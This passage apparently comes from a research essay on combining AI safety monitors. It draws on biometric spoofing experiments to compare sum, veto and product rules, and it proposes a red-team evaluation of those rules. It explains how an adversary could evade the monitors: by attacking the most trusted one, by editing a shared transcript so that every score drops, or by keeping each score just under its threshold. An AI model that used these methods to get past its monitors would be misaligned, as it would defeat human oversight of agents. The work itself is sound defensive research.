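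Fakes made in practice usually fool a system less often than perfect copies would. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) confirmed that one fake trait can defeat a system, but found that assuming a perfect copy can be too pessimistic. *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (Akhtar, 2012) gives detailed figures from experiments with real fakes. Akhtar set each rule's threshold to accept 1% of impostors who presented their own face and fingerprint, then measured how many got through when one of the two was faked. The table gives averages over 25 runs with the most convincing fakes.

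| Rule | Genuine users rejected | Accepted with a fake face | Accepted with a fake fingerprint | Accepted with a perfect fingerprint copy (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 17.4% | 15.6% | 28.4% | 69.0% |
| Weighted sum | 5.1% | 2.2% | 64.9% | 95.1% |
| Product | 5.2% | 1.9% | 63.2% | 94.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.5% | 1.2% | 64.9% | 95.2% |
| Likelihood ratio adjusted for fakes | 5.6% | 1.2% | 64.7% | 94.9% |

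The fingerprint matcher was much more accurate than the face matcher, so the fitted rules relied on it more. This made them good at telling genuine users from ordinary impostors but easy to defeat with a fake fingerprint. The plain sum depended less on the fingerprint, but it rejected over three times as many genuine users and was far more vulnerable to fake faces. Similarly, the best monitor is the most rewarding one to attack because its approval has the most weight.

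A small shift in the trusted score can be enough to let an adversary through. Akhtar and colleagues used scores from 517 people to simulate attacks on the likelihood ratio with fake fingerprints of varying quality. In one system that normally accepted 1% of impostors, more than half got through once the average and spread of the fake fingerprint scores had moved just over 15% of the way from an impostor's to a genuine user's. Impostors without fakes rarely scored even that well on fingerprints, so the rule treated a mediocre match as strong evidence of a genuine user.

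Akhtar did not test a rule that requires both traits to match. The product rule comes closest, because a score near zero makes the whole product small, but it did no better than the weighted sum, evidently because many impostors' faces scored too far above zero to keep the product low. If a rule requires both traits to match and the face matcher alone accepts 5% of impostors, even a perfect copy of a fingerprint can't raise acceptance above 5%. However, the rule would also reject genuine users whenever the weaker matcher failed to recognise them. Likewise, if an adversary fools monitor A but does not affect B or C, an any-alarm rule misses only the actions that B and C both miss.

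#### Planning for the worst fake

Rodrigues and colleagues proposed two rules for systems that face fakes, one using fuzzy logic and the other extending the likelihood ratio. The extended ratio assumes that some impostors may have a perfect copy. Akhtar's version of this ratio, in the last row of the table, hardly reduced the success of fake fingerprints. With cruder fakes and a stricter threshold, it accepted 9.6% of fake fingerprints, compared with 10.0% for the ordinary ratio, and rejected 8.3% of genuine users, compared with 4.6%. Akhtar left out the measure of sample quality that Rodrigues and colleagues had included, so this is not a full test of their proposal.

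It may be better to plan for a range of attacks than to assume either that monitor A works normally or that the adversary controls it completely. In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) modelled the score of a fake biometric sample as a random mixture of a genuine user's score and an impostor's, and varied the mixture to represent both known and unfamiliar fakes. They report that rules designed this way can better balance performance with and without an attack. A company could do something similar by testing its rule with A's risk score lowered by various amounts.

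There is also a little evidence on ordered rules. *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric system under spoofing attacks* compares systems that check face and fingerprint in sequence with systems that combine both scores at once. Faking one trait could defeat either kind, but checking in sequence could give a good balance of accuracy, speed and robustness.

In biometrics, a fake fingerprint has no effect on the face matcher, so an impostor must make two fakes to fool both. AI monitors often read the same action and transcript, so one change to the text could lower all their scores. A veto therefore probably protects less in agent monitoring than in biometrics, unless the monitors read different evidence. Combining biometric traits had some value even against an impostor who faked them all. Akhtar found that an impostor with both fakes was less likely to defeat the combined system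 than an impostor with one fake was to defeat a system that used only that trait.

### The same monitors against an adversary who knows the rule

None of this evidence compares a sum, a veto, a priority order and outranking on AI monitors under attack. The red-team results for Constitutional Classifiers++ don't isolate the effect of the combining rule either, because the versions differed in both their monitors and how they combined them.

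A direct test would use the same monitors with every rule, with thresholds matched and frozen as in the experiment proposed earlier for comparing sums with vetoes. Testers who know the rule, its weights and its thresholds would try to get an agent to complete a harmful task without being stopped. They would have the same time and number of attempts against each rule.

Testers have to develop new attacks for each rule. If researchers test a veto with attacks developed against the average, the veto will seem more robust than it is, because nobody will have tried to get each score just below its threshold. Testing the average with attacks developed against a veto would likewise overstate its robustness.

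The bell-curve example suggests that the ranking of the rules will depend on what the testers can influence. The researchers should run the test once with testers who can affect the evidence for only one monitor and once with testers who can affect it for all of them. They should also compare testers who have a private copy of the monitors with testers who don't, because a copy lets testers rehearse and fail without consequences. Another group should try to stop harmless work by provoking false alarms, since a veto could do best in every other comparison and still block too much harmless work to be usable.

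For each rule, the researchers would report the share of attempts that succeeded, the number of alarms before the first success, and how much harmless work the system stopped. They would need about 435 independent attempts against each rule to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one. One person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so 435 attempts by five testers would provide much less evidence than 435 by a hundred.
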